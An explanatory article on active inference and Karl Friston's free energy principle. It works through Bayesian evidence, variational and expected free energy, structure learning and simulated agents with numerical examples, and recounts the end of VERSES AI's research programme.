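# Active inference as a physics of intelligence: how agents are said to perceive, learn and act by maximising model evidence

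## What is active inference, and why is it called a physics of intelligence?

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. According to the theory, an agent has a statistical model of its world, and all its behaviour serves to keep its observations in line with that model. It can do this by revising its beliefs, or by acting to change what it observes. Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold may conclude that the heating has failed, or may turn it up. In active inference, both responses raise the same quantity, the Bayesian evidence for the agent's model.

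The neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London (UCL), introduced the ideas behind active inference in the mid-2000s to explain the brain. He and a large group of collaborators have since applied them to cells, societies, robots and artificial intelligence (AI). They now derive these ideas from the claim that any physical system that keeps its form in a changing world behaves as if it were gathering evidence for a model of that world, which is why active inference is called "a physics of intelligence". Judging such a broad claim requires some terms from probability theory and from the rival tradition of reinforcement learning.

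### The vocabulary of belief

Active inference depends on the Bayesian reading of probability, in which a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. The engineer Bert de Vries (2026) gives a classroom example in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*. A teacher writes a whole number between 1 and 100 on the back of a blackboard. A student with no clue gives each number a probability of 1/100, while the teacher, who wrote 57, gives 57 a probability of one. When the board is turned round, the student's probabilities change, although the number does not. In this literature, a *belief* is a probability distribution of this kind. Its holder need not be conscious or have a language, and sometimes only an outside observer ascribes the belief to the system.

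Most of the other terms fit into one medical example, also from de Vries. One person in a hundred has some disease. A test comes out positive for 95 per cent of the people who have it and, wrongly, for 15 per cent of the people who don't. Multiplying these figures gives the probability of each combination of health and test result:

| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.0095 | 0.0005 |
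| Healthy | 0.1485 | 0.8415 |
| Total | 0.1580 | 0.8420 |

The 1 per cent is the *prior*, the belief about a patient before any test. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed result under each possible cause. For a positive result, it is 0.95 if the patient is ill and 0.15 if not. The four numbers in the upper two rows make up a *generative model*, a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. One could use it to generate imaginary patients and their test results. When a real patient tests positive, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the belief after the observation. Here the posterior is 0.0095 divided by 0.158, or about 6 per cent. People who neglect how rare the disease is tend to expect a figure nearer 95 per cent.

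The 0.158 in the bottom row is the *model evidence*, also called the marginal likelihood. It is the probability that the model gives to the observation after averaging over everything unknown, here whether the patient is ill or healthy. The doctor can use it to compare models. A rival model in which one person in ten has the disease gives a positive result a probability of 0.23, so a single positive result favours the rival by a factor of about 1.5.

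*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of model evidence, so less probable results have higher surprisal. With natural logarithms, a positive test has a surprisal of 1.85 and a negative one 0.17. Minimising surprisal is therefore the same as maximising evidence, and writers on active inference use the two interchangeably. *Entropy* is the average surprisal expected before the result is known. It is 0.44 for this test, 0.69 for a fair coin and zero for a test that always comes back negative. *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The doctor's posterior departs from the prior by only 0.06, because the patient is probably healthy even after the positive test.

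In a realistic model, there are too many unknowns to compute the average exactly. Active inference therefore uses *variational free energy*, a computable upper bound on surprisal, which is why the word "energy" appears in so many titles in the field.

### The vocabulary of reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the family of methods that train or plan behaviour to maximise expected cumulative reward. In the doctor example, the *state* is the true situation, here whether the patient is ill, and the *actions* are to treat, to test again or to send the patient home. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, so sending an ill patient home might carry a heavy penalty. The *value* of a state is the total reward the doctor can expect from that point on, and a *policy* is a rule from situations to actions, such as "treat after two positive tests".

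The doctor never observes the illness itself, only test results. RL researchers call a decision problem in which the agent sees only clues to the true state a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. A good way to solve one is to keep a belief about the state, update it by Bayes' rule and act on it. So beliefs and Bayesian updating are not unique to active inference. RL and active inference differ over what the agent is trying to maximise. They also use the word "policy" differently. In active inference it usually means a particular sequence of actions ("test again, then treat").

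### From brain scans to a general principle

The mathematics began as a tool for analysing brain scans. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) trace this history in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, an editorial for a journal issue honouring Friston's 65th birthday. Friston's early contribution was statistical parametric mapping, which estimates how much of the signal at each point in a brain image is explained by an experimental condition. Dynamic causal modelling came next. Researchers use it to compare several candidate networks of brain regions, each a generative model of the recorded signal. They prefer the network with the greatest evidence, which they approximate with free energy.

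Friston then proposed that the brain itself uses this statistical method. *A theory of cortical responses* (2005) argues that the cortex holds a generative model of what causes its sensations. Higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, lower areas send prediction errors back up, and the brain adjusts its beliefs until the errors shrink. Neuroscientists call this scheme predictive coding. It predates Friston's version, and Parr and colleagues note that an early application was to the retina.

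The free energy principle followed within a few years and added action. A brain can close the gap between prediction and sensation by changing its beliefs or by moving the body to change the sensations. On this account, a motor command is a prediction of how a limb is about to feel, which reflexes then fulfil. During the 2010s, Friston and others extended the principle from brains to anything with a suitable statistical boundary, whether an organelle, an organism or a society. This boundary, which they call a *Markov blanket*, consists of the states that separate a system from its surroundings. Once these states are known, the inside and outside are statistically independent.

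In *The Self-Evidencing Brain* (2016), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy called this idea *self-evidencing*, which means acting and updating beliefs to gather evidence for the model one embodies. By staying in water, for example, a fish keeps receiving the sensations that a model of a fish's life makes probable.

### The white paper of 2022

A version aimed at AI appeared as a white paper in December 2022. Its revised text, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), defines intelligence as the ability to build up "evidence for a generative model of one's sensed world". The section "Model evidence is all you need" describes perception, learning and action as ways of raising this evidence. An agent perceives by updating its beliefs about the current situation, and learns by updating the model's parameters, which are slower-changing quantities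 such as the error rate of a test. It acts by choosing whatever it expects to raise the evidence in future. The paper concludes that, from this perspective, "model evidence is the only thing that needs to be optimized".

The step to action works only if the model encodes preferences as prior beliefs, an assumption the same passage states in parentheses. An agent that wants warmth must have a model in which warmth is probable, and that part of the model is called a *prior preference*. So an active inference agent still needs the goals that an RL designer would write into a reward, but its designer has to put them in the model or let them develop there.

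Friston and colleagues mean the word "physics" literally. Their white paper proposes treating the study of intelligence as a branch of physics. An object exists as a separate thing, they observe, because most of the universe does not directly influence most of the object. Air temperature, for example, affects the organs only through the skin. They argue that such a boundary lasts in a changing world only to the extent that something predicts and controls the conditions at the boundary, which requires at least an implicit model of what lies outside. They trace this idea to mid-twentieth-century cybernetics, particularly the good regulator theorem, according to which any system that controls part of its environment must contain a structure that mirrors that part.

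If the argument works, it applies to many things besides people. The white paper gives examples of intelligence in slime moulds that navigate as a colony and in schools of fish that sense light gradients no single fish could detect, and Friston and colleagues extend the talk of inference "from rocks to rockstars". But a definition that a rock satisfies to some degree cannot separate intelligent things from the rest, so an account of intelligence also has to explain how the rockstar's model differs from the rock's. Friston and colleagues do allow for such differences. They write that only physically complex systems, such as people, are capable of explicit symbolic communication and mathematical reasoning.

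For AI, they recommend building networks of agents, including people, that share parts of their models with one another. They contrast this with the common practice of adding more data, parameters or layers to a single system.

### VERSES and the research groups

The white paper's twenty authors all list the research laboratory of the company VERSES AI among their affiliations, and the last two listed, Dan Mapes and Gabriel René, are the company's founders. The paper was therefore a company's research programme as well as a scientific argument.

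That programme has ended. In November 2025 the company cut staff while arranging new funding, according to VERSES AI's *VERSES Announces Financing Agreement with a Notional Value of CAD$14 Million* (2025). On 10 February 2026 VERSES AI (2026) reported that both founders had resigned for personal reasons. On 18 June VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development. The board cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of product development and the time needed to reach revenue. The interim chief executive described four months of failed attempts to raise funds, merge or sell assets. Friston, the chief science officer, resigned, as did the chief technology officer and chief operating officer, after disagreements with the board over matters that included unpaid wages. The next day the exchange Cboe Canada suspended trading in the shares and opened a 90-day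 review of the listing, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026). At the last share price, the company was worth about C$3.7 million.

The academic field never depended on VERSES, and it continues. Friston remains at UCL. Thomas Parr works at Oxford, Giovanni Pezzulo at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, and de Vries at Eindhoven University of Technology, where the interest is in engineering. Maxwell Ramstead, the white paper's second author, has co-founded another company, Noumenal Labs. The field also still attracts some investment. Friston founded Stanhope AI in 2023 with Rosalyn Moran, a computational neuroscientist at King's College London. The company raised $8 million in February 2026 and planned field trials for the same year, according to *Stanhope AI secures $8m to accelerate next‑generation, brain‑inspired intelligence* (2026), published by UCLB, UCL's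 commercialisation arm and a backer of the company. The Active Inference Institute, which promotes the field, began its sixth year with 33 scientific advisers, according to its *January 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

### Three claims under one name

Even insiders find it hard to say what sort of theory this is. In the abstract for a September 2026 talk, listed in the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), Ramstead notes that people have taken the free energy principle to be an empirical principle, a mathematical theory of every "thing", a metaphysics of mind, a theory of consciousness and a theory of meaning. Ramstead finds it difficult to see how all of these could be true at once, and concedes that in some respects the principle has yet to live up to the hype. In AI, most of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between a principle about physical systems, a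 theory of the brain and a method for building agents.

The free energy principle proper is the claim that one can describe any physical system that persists behind a Markov blanket as minimising variational free energy. This is a piece of mathematics, so no measurement could refute it, but critics can ask whether the derivation is valid and whether real animals and machines meet its assumptions. De Vries writes only that "under suitable assumptions" such systems behave as if they minimised free energy.

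The theory of the brain is much easier to refute than the principle, because it makes claims about what neurons compute. Parr and colleagues link the passing of predictions and errors to particular populations of cells in the deep and superficial layers of the cortex. Experiments could show that these cells don't carry those signals. The principle would survive such a result, because researchers could describe the same brain with a different generative model.

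As a method for building agents, active inference has to outperform other methods at some task. De Vries thinks it suits robotics, where machines must act on time, with a limited battery, on data that arrive irregularly. He suspects that a football team of toddlers would defeat the reigning champion humanoid robots, even though AI systems based on language models now rival or surpass human experts at writing code and processing documents. He says he offers no benchmark comparisons, so his case remains a well-motivated proposal. If the fall of VERSES counts against any claim about active inference, it is this one, but the evidence is weak because a firm with a good method can still run out of money, and the board's complaint about product development does not show whether the method was at fault.

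Establishing one of these claims does little to establish the others. Even if brains work exactly as Friston proposes, a robot might still walk better using another method, since its hardware and history are different. Yet within a page of the white paper, Friston and colleagues move from arguing that everything that exists can count as engaging in inference to saying that next-generation AI systems must have explicit beliefs about the state of the world. If the description fits everything, it already fits a thermostat and a language model, so it gives an engineer no reason to prefer one design to another. A reason to prefer explicit beliefs has to come from how agents with such beliefs perform, or from how well people can inspect and correct them.

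## How do inference, learning and model selection all maximise evidence?

The doctor could work out the evidence for a positive test by adding two numbers, one for an ill patient and one for a healthy one. Each further unknown multiplies the number of cases to add up. De Vries gives the example of a small model with 80 unknown parameters that can each take ten values. Its evidence is a sum of 10⁸⁰ terms, about as many as there are electrons in the universe. That is too many to add up, and the posterior can't be computed either, because Bayes' rule divides by the evidence. An agent that maximises evidence therefore needs a substitute that it can compute.

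### Free energy as a stand-in for surprisal

The stand-in is variational free energy, or F. The agent starts with a trial belief q about the hidden states s, which can be any probability distribution over them, and scores it against the observation o:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

Here p(o, s) is the joint probability from the generative model, and the sum runs over the states. The agent varies q to make F as small as it can, hence the name "variational". It keeps the sum manageable by considering only simple beliefs, such as bell curves or beliefs that treat the unknowns as independent.

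Writing the joint probability as p(s | o) p(o) shows why a small F is worth having:

F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The term −ln p(o) is the surprisal. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trial belief q and the true posterior, is never negative. So F never falls below the surprisal, and equals it only when q is exactly the posterior.

Writing the joint probability the other way round, as p(o | s) p(s), splits F into complexity minus accuracy:

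F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation, measured as the average log-likelihood.

Suppose an animal is looking for food that is equally likely to be on its left or its right. A cue says "left" with probability 0.8 if the food is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. The cue says "left". The evidence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprisal is 0.693. Three beliefs that the animal might adopt score as follows:

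| Belief (left, right) | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| (1, 0) | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

The exact posterior, (0.8, 0.2), gives the lowest F, which equals the surprisal. If the animal ignores the cue, its complexity term is zero but its beliefs explain the cue badly. If it becomes certain, its beliefs explain the cue best but move too far from its prior. These two errors happen to give the same F because the cue is right eight times in ten. Ignoring the cue would be the worse error if it were right nine times in ten, and becoming certain would be worse if it were right six times in ten.

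Machine-learning researchers use F with its sign reversed. They call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and train models such as variational autoencoders by maximising it. Active inference adds the claim that an agent needs no other kind of objective.

### Passing messages on a graph

An agent can easily try out beliefs about one hidden state, but with thousands of states a full table of beliefs would be as unmanageable as the evidence itself, so the agent has to split the problem up. A *factor graph* is a diagram of a generative model that shows where the problem can be split. Each node represents one factor of the model, such as a prior or a likelihood, and each line represents a variable shared by the nodes it connects. In De Vries's example, which has seven variables with ten possible values each, summing over every combination takes about a million operations. Using the graph's structure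 reduces this to a few hundred, because each factor involves only a few of the variables.

The nodes send one another messages, which are lists of numbers with one entry for each value of the variable on the line. To compute a message, a node multiplies its factor by the messages arriving on its other lines, then sums over the variables on those lines.

Suppose the food stays on the same side from one day to the next with probability 0.9. Yesterday's cue pointed left, so the animal's belief about yesterday is (0.8, 0.2). The node that links the two days turns this into the message (0.74, 0.26) for today. Today's cue points right, which sends the message (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying the two messages entry by entry and rescaling gives 42 per cent for the left and 58 per cent for the right. A message also runs backwards, so today's cue lowers the animal's confidence that the food was on the left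 yesterday from 80 to 58 per cent.

This procedure is belief propagation, also known as the sum-product algorithm. Engineers can use it without reference to free energy, but it can also be derived from free energy. The derivation replaces the single trial belief with a small belief for each factor and each variable, and neighbouring beliefs must agree about any variable they share. The *Bethe free energy* adds up the free energies of the factors and corrects for counting the shared variables twice. De Vries explains that the message rules of belief propagation are the conditions under which this total is stationary, meaning that no small change in the beliefs alters it. The answer is exact on a graph without loops but approximate on a graph with loops, where the Bethe free energy can drop below the surprisal and so is no longer a guaranteed bound.

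Stricter constraints on the beliefs give algorithms that need less computation. The common "mean-field" version treats the unknowns as independent, which tends to make an agent too confident. De Vries likes this choice of approximations because an engineer can save computation in one part of the graph and not another. In the open-source toolbox RxInfer, a node recalculates only when a message that reaches it changes, and a robot that runs out of time can act on whatever beliefs it has.

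### Learning by counting

So far the animal has known how reliable the cue is. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of unknown, which change at different speeds. An agent infers states, such as where the food is, from moment to moment, and learns parameters, such as the reliability of the cue, over many trials. It settles the model's structure, meaning which states and connections the model should contain, only after collecting enough data to judge. *Supervised structure learning* (2023) describes the three as nested optimisations of the same quantity. One free energy can cover both states and parameters because q can be a belief about anything unknown. Complexity then measures how far the beliefs about both have moved.

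In models with discrete states, the agent usually stores its beliefs about parameters as *Dirichlet counts*, which are running tallies of how often each outcome has occurred with each state. Suppose the animal's tallies for food on the left are 8 "left" cues and 2 "right" cues, and its tallies for food on the right are the reverse. The estimated reliability of the cue is 8/10, or 0.8. The animal then gets a "left" cue but never finds out where the food was. It divides the observation according to its posterior, adding 0.8 to the "left" tally for food on the left and 0.2 to the "left" tally for food on the right. Its estimate of how often the cue is "left" when the food is on the left rises to 8.8/10.8, or 0.815. Larger tallies represent greater confidence, so the same cue changes the estimate less. If the tallies were 80 and 20, the estimate would rise only to 0.802.

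When the animal sees where the food was, adding one to a tally is the exact Bayesian update. When it doesn't, dividing the observation among the possible locations minimises F, assuming that beliefs about states and parameters are independent.

Even this small step depends on the approximation. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, compared the published equations for one family of active inference models with the reference program in SPM, the software package that grew out of Friston's work on brain scans. The equations average the logarithms of all the reliabilities that the tallies allow, whereas the program averages the reliabilities and then takes the logarithm. With tallies of 8 and 2, the probability that the food is on the left after a "left" cue is about 0.83 under the equations and 0.80 under the program. The program also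 leaves out the backward messages, so it would not use today's cue to revise yesterday's belief.

### Comparing and pruning models

To choose a structure, the agent compares whole models by their evidence. De Vries illustrates this with a coin that lands heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, tails, heads. One model has a strong prior belief that the coin favours tails, equivalent to having already seen 100 heads and 500 tails. The other has a milder prior belief, equivalent to 8 heads and 13 tails. The evidence is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the strongly biased model and about ten times higher, 4.8 × 10⁻³, for the milder one. After the milder model is updated on the seven tosses, its predicted chance of heads on the next toss is 0.43, between its prior expectation of 0.38 and the observed frequency of 0.57.

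Comparing many models like this would normally mean fitting each one to all the data. *Bayesian model reduction* avoids the repetition. The agent fits one full model that contains every candidate component, and treats each simpler model as the same model with a different prior, usually one that rules some component out. For a model built from tallies, the evidence depends only on the tallies before and after learning:

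evidence = B(tallies after) / B(tallies before)

B is the beta function, which depends only on the tallies. The difference between the two sets of tallies summarises the data, so the agent can add it to any other prior and score the resulting model without going back to the observations.

Suppose the animal's model allows for three cues, "left", "right" and silence, with a starting tally of one for each. In ten trials with food on the left, it hears "left" eight times and "right" twice, and no trial is silent. A reduced model that rules out silence has six times the evidence of the full model, because the full model assigned some probability to silence, which never occurred. After 100 trials without silence, the factor would be 51. Ruling out silence is risky, though, because a single silent trial would then have zero probability and infinite surprisal. Friston and colleagues mention giving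 a pruned component a small tally, such as 1/32, instead of zero.

*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) applies the method to a mechanical system. A model first learned by interacting with the system. Model reduction then removed four redundant states from the part of the model that represented the position of a load.

In *Supervised structure learning*, the agent can also add components to its model, such as another hidden state. Given a new observation, it compares the model with and without the extra component, using both free energy and a prior over models. This prior comes from expected free energy, the score that active inference uses for plans. In Friston and colleagues' version, it favours models in which observations carry a lot of information about states. The agent's choice of structure therefore depends on this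 prior as well as on the evidence from the current data.

### Structure learning in simulated agents

Friston and colleagues tested structure learning on a simulated guessing game. Three balls, each red, green or blue, lie in a row. The agent can look at only one ball at a time and has to name the correct colour, which depends on a hidden rule. If the centre ball is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball. If it is blue, the answer is the colour of the right ball, and if it is green, the answer is green. The agent knew how the game worked except for this rule.

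The agent began with 81 candidate rules, which it averaged into one full model. It kept tallies until Bayesian model reduction put the log odds of one rule against all the others above 16, or nearly nine million to one, and then discarded the rest. Over 64 games, an agent that chose its moves to learn about the colours of the balls, the parameters and the rules took an average of 19.4 trials to find the rule. One that sought information only about the colours took 28.5. An agent that sought no information failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half of the games.

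One of the 64 information-seeking agents settled on a wrong rule after just six trials. Friston and colleagues treat this as a case of jumping to conclusions, which no threshold can rule out. The error is more troubling than that, because the true rule was on the list, and with exact Bayesian updating a wrong rule would pass such a threshold in fewer than one game in 100,000. The computed odds for the wrong rule must have been far too high, presumably because the tallies include guesses about balls the agent had not yet looked at.

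The list of rules is a bigger limitation. The colours, the agent's gaze and its choice can combine in 432 ways, so there are 2⁴³² ways to label the combinations correct or incorrect. The researchers cut these to 81 by assuming that the colour of one particular ball always determines which ball to copy, so most of the structure learning was done before the agent started. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that they address only a small part of the problem that inspired them, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover.

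An agent can reuse a structure it already has. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) simulated a task from rodent research in which a reward moves around a maze in a fixed cycle of four places. The places change from one block of trials to the next, but the cycle stays the same. The agent already had a map of the maze's 105 locations. At a higher level it learned a *schema*, an abstract model of the cycle, and it kept separate tallies that linked each step of the cycle to a location. In a new block, it could keep the schema and relearn only the links.

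Each agent ran through 40 blocks of 10,000 steps. The agent that learned its schema along the way needed about 80 fewer steps to collect four rewards than a schema-free agent already trained on half of the layouts (95 per cent confidence interval 55.5 to 106). An efficient round takes about 32 steps. The schema-learning agent's advantage over a schema-free agent already trained on all 40 layouts was 12 steps, which could have been chance (−2.7 to 27.5). Learning a schema therefore helped roughly as much as prior training on every layout. All the agents shared the same basic design, so the experiment does not show how other methods would have done.

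In a further version, the agent kept a library of links and could recognise a layout when it came back. With repeated layouts, it reached 95 per cent of the best possible reward rate about 510 steps sooner than an agent that relearned the links each time, but the library made no clear difference when all the layouts were new. The agent added a new set of links whenever its expected log-likelihood fell below −5, a threshold the researchers had fixed in advance, rather than by comparing the evidence for two models. The researchers also decided how many versions of a state the agent could distinguish. In a harder task, in which B came up twice in each cycle, an agent given two versions needed about 13 fewer steps per round than an agent with one.

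Large models follow the theory less closely. A *renormalising generative model* stacks many small models in a hierarchy so that active inference can handle images and video games. A fast procedure builds the hierarchy from data. It groups pixels that tend to vary together, assigns a hidden state to each distinct pattern within a group, and uses the sequence of states as data for the next level. For example, if a pair of pixels goes through (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1), the states are 1, 2, 2 and 3. As Zaghw and colleagues point out, this procedure constructs a model directly, without using the equations for comparing models by evidence. They translated the reference program into Python and reproduced its output in every test, which they take as proof that the translation is faithful, not as support for the framework.

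The theory is therefore most unified in its account of the faster processes, inference and learning. Agents infer states and learn parameters by reducing free energy, subject to the approximations. Evidence is one possible criterion for choosing a model's structure, but the published agents often rely on a list, a threshold or a construction rule that their designers supplied.

### Does evidence prevent overfitting?

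A model overfits when it captures chance features of the data it has seen and then predicts new data badly. In the white paper, Friston and colleagues write that minimising complexity "serves to limit overfitting and poor generalization".

This is to be expected, because probabilities have to add up to one, so a model that could have produced many different data sets must give each of them a small probability. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) recount the example of Mercury's orbit. An undiscovered planet or an altered law of gravity could have explained many different orbits, whereas general relativity could explain very few. The real orbit was among those few, so general relativity has much higher evidence than its rivals. Lotfi and colleagues also say that evidence has been very successful in practice for tuning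 Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models, where it works much better than repeatedly holding back part of the data as a test.

Their main argument, though, is that evidence measures how probable the data were before the model learned from them, while generalisation is about how well the model predicts afterwards. De Vries's seven coin tosses are enough to show the difference. This table adds four models to his two:

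| Prior belief about the chance of heads | Evidence for the seven tosses | Forecast for the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly biased towards tails | 0.00046 | 0.17 |
| Mildly biased towards tails | 0.0048 | 0.43 |
| Every value equally likely | 0.0036 | 0.56 |
| Almost certainly near 0 or near 1 | 0.00008 | 0.57 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 0.0078 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 4/7 | 0.0084 | 0.57 |

If the coin is fair, the model that starts with every value equally likely makes a better forecast than the mildly biased one, despite having less evidence. A fair-coin model beats both of de Vries's models, but comparing only those two can't show that a third would have done better. According to *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020), evidence identifies the true model as data accumulate if that model is among the candidates.

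The model whose prior puts the chance of heads near 0 or near 1 shows how much the prior can affect the evidence. This prior makes it almost certain that the coin has two heads or two tails. After seven tosses the model's forecast is almost the same as that of the model with the even prior, yet its evidence is more than 40 times lower. The evidence is the product of the probabilities a model gave to each toss, based on the tosses before it. The first toss was heads, and this model gave the tails that followed a probability of less than 1 per cent. Its later forecasts were about as good as the other model's, but that low probability remains in the product. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) notes more generally that evidence can be highly sensitive to features of the prior that have no effect on the conclusions drawn from the data, and such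 features are easy to overlook.

Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving the early forecasts out of the product. In their experiments with neural networks, the resulting score tracked generalisation better. They do not expect it to prevent overfitting, because a modeller can fit the remaining data too.

Overfitting becomes likely when the agent can adjust its priors after seeing the data. Friston and colleagues describe model selection as choosing, once the data are in, the prior that diverges least from the posterior, but they mean a choice from a limited set. Suppose the set is unlimited and seven tosses of a coin come up heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, tails, heads. If the coin has a constant chance of heads, the best prior is complete certainty that the chance is 4/7, the frequency in the data. A model that predicts this exact sequence does better still. Its evidence is 1, the highest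 possible, and its complexity is zero, but it is useless for predicting the eighth toss. To restore the penalty for complexity, the agent has to assign prior probabilities to such models before it sees the tosses. There are 128 possible sequences of seven tosses, and so 128 models of this kind. An agent that spreads its prior belief evenly over them gets evidence of 1/128, the same as for a fair coin.

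Lotfi and colleagues found the same problem with a flexible prior. They trained a small neural network to set the prior mean of a Gaussian process so as to maximise evidence. The resulting model fitted the training data but made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere. They also found that, in some cases, neural network designs with higher evidence generalised worse. Most active inference agents use far smaller models, and a researcher has usually restricted the candidates by hand. This restriction prevents much of the overfitting, but it weakens as agents start to propose their own models.

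Approximate inference can also change which model an agent selects, because an agent that minimises F cannot measure the surprisal separately. Suppose the animal in the food example can hold only all-or-nothing beliefs. After a "left" cue, its lowest possible F is 0.916, although the surprisal is 0.693. A cruder model leaves out the food and gives a "left" cue a probability of 0.45. It has nothing hidden to infer, so its F equals its surprisal, 0.799. An animal that selects models by free energy would therefore choose the cruder model and end up with no concept of food, even though the model that includes food has more evidence.

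Lotfi and colleagues describe a similar distortion in the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a single bell curve. If several separate parameter values explain the data equally well, the curve covers only one of them. In their example, widening the prior to include more of these values left the true evidence roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate kept falling. A comparison based on that estimate would therefore favour the narrow prior without justification.

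De Vries thinks that F is the better criterion anyway. A robot has limited time and energy, so a model it can use efficiently may serve it better than one with more evidence. He interprets the gap between F and surprisal as how much computation inference takes. But the gap measures how far the robot's belief is from the correct posterior, so an exact calculation leaves no gap, however much time and energy it uses.

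## How does an evidence maximiser choose what to do?

An agent can score a belief by how well it accounts for an observation, but it can't score a plan this way because the observations the plan will produce don't exist yet. An animal choosing between two doors, for example, can only forecast what it might see behind each one. Active inference therefore scores plans with a second quantity, *expected free energy*, or G. The claim that an agent needs to optimise only model evidence depends on whether G is itself a form of evidence or an additional objective.

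### From free energy to expected free energy

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, reason that plans determine future observations, so an agent should expect in advance to follow plans that will keep its free energy low. They make two changes to the formula for F. They average over the observations that the agent predicts under a plan π, as well as over the hidden states. They also replace the probability of an observation with the agent's prior preference for it, p*(o):

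G(π) = Σ q(o, s | π) ln [q(s | π) / (p(s | o) p*(o))]

The forecast q(o, s | π) combines the states that the agent expects under the plan with the likelihood of each observation in each state. The term p(s | o) is the exact posterior, which the agent usually can't compute. Friston and colleagues replace it with q(s | o, π), the belief that the agent expects to hold after seeing o. This is where the approximation enters, and it gives the first reading of G:

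G ≈ −Σ q(o, s | π) ln [q(s | o, π) / q(s | π)] − Σ q(o | π) ln p*(o)

The first sum is the plan's *epistemic value*, the information its observations should yield about the hidden states. The second is the expected log-preference. A plan has a low G if the agent expects to learn a lot from it, to get what it prefers, or both.

The second reading comes from Bayes' rule, by which the ratio of the later belief to the earlier one equals p(o | s) / q(o | π). Substituting this gives

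G ≈ KL[q(o | π) ‖ p*(o)] + Σ q(s | π) H[p(o | s)]

The divergence is the *risk*, which measures how far the forecast departs from the preferences. The other term, the *ambiguity*, is the entropy H that the observations would still have if the agent knew the state. Friston and colleagues give the example of a noisy discotheque, where you can know exactly where you are and still not know what you will hear.

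The two readings are equal as long as the agent's expected beliefs follow from its forecast by Bayes' rule. An agent that uses a cruder method of inference may get different values from the two readings. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a review for deep-learning researchers, explicitly assumes a good approximate posterior when it expresses risk in terms of outcomes. The second reading is easier to compute because it needs no posterior.

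In the 2017 scheme, the agent gives each plan a prior probability proportional to exp(−γG), rather than simply picking the plan with the lowest G. The precision γ sets how strongly the agent favours plans with lower G.

### Two doors and a cue

Suppose food is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. The agent has two moves, and once it opens a door its choice is final. Its log-preference is +3 for food and −3 for an empty room. It can also look at a perfectly reliable cue, which has a log-preference of 0.

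Three plans score as follows:

| Plan | Epistemic value | Expected log-preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Cue, then left | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Cue, then the door it indicates | 0.69 | 3 | −3.69 |

These scores leave out a constant, which the agent must subtract from every log-preference to turn them into log-probabilities whose probabilities add up to one. If an unused move counts as a neutral observation with a log-preference of 0, every plan has two observations, so the constant does not affect the ranking of plans.

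Opening the left door reveals where the food is, because an empty room means that it is on the right. The expected information gain is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69. The expected log-preference is half of 3 plus half of −3, which is zero, so the expected free energy is −0.69. Adding risk and ambiguity gives the same total. The forecast has an entropy of 0.69, so the risk is −0.69 (it is negative only because of the missing constant). The ambiguity is zero because the location of the food determines what the agent will see.

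The fixed sequence "cue, then left" is no better. The agent learns the food's location one move earlier, but the plan sends it to the left door even when the cue points right.

This calculation counts the information once. Friston and colleagues' 2017 formula scores each time step separately and adds the scores, but its forecast for the second step leaves out what the agent will have learned at the first. It would therefore count the discovery of the food's location twice for "cue, then left", giving a G of −1.39. An agent using that formula would sensibly look at the cue first, but only because of this double counting.

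Under the third plan, the agent chooses its second move after seeing the cue. This plan always ends with food and scores −3.69. With γ = 1, an agent choosing between this plan and immediately opening either door would look at the cue first about 91 per cent of the time.

Looking first is better here because the agent can act on the cue, and the food it will get by doing so accounts for the whole advantage of 3. Epistemic value is the same for all three plans, 0.69, because each ends with the agent knowing where the food is.

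### Sophisticated inference

In 2021 Friston and others proposed *sophisticated inference*, which scores plans of the third kind. It searches a tree of possible futures, branching on what the agent might see as well as what it might do. In the two-door example, the search starts from the last move. If the cue has pointed left, opening the left door scores −3 and the right door +3, so the agent would open the left. If the cue has pointed right, it would open the right door, which also scores −3. The search then moves back a step and adds the −0.69 for looking at the cue, which gives −3.69.

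The term "sophisticated" refers to beliefs about future beliefs. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) explain it more simply as letting later actions depend on what the agent finds. They tested this in a simulated "Reactivity Maze", where the goal is one of two places on a ring of five. Reaching the goal can give a reward of 1, reaching the wrong place can give −1, and a safe spot off the ring gives 0.33. A cue reveals the goal but then moves the agent to a random place on the ring, so the right next move depends on both what the cue showed and where the agent landed.

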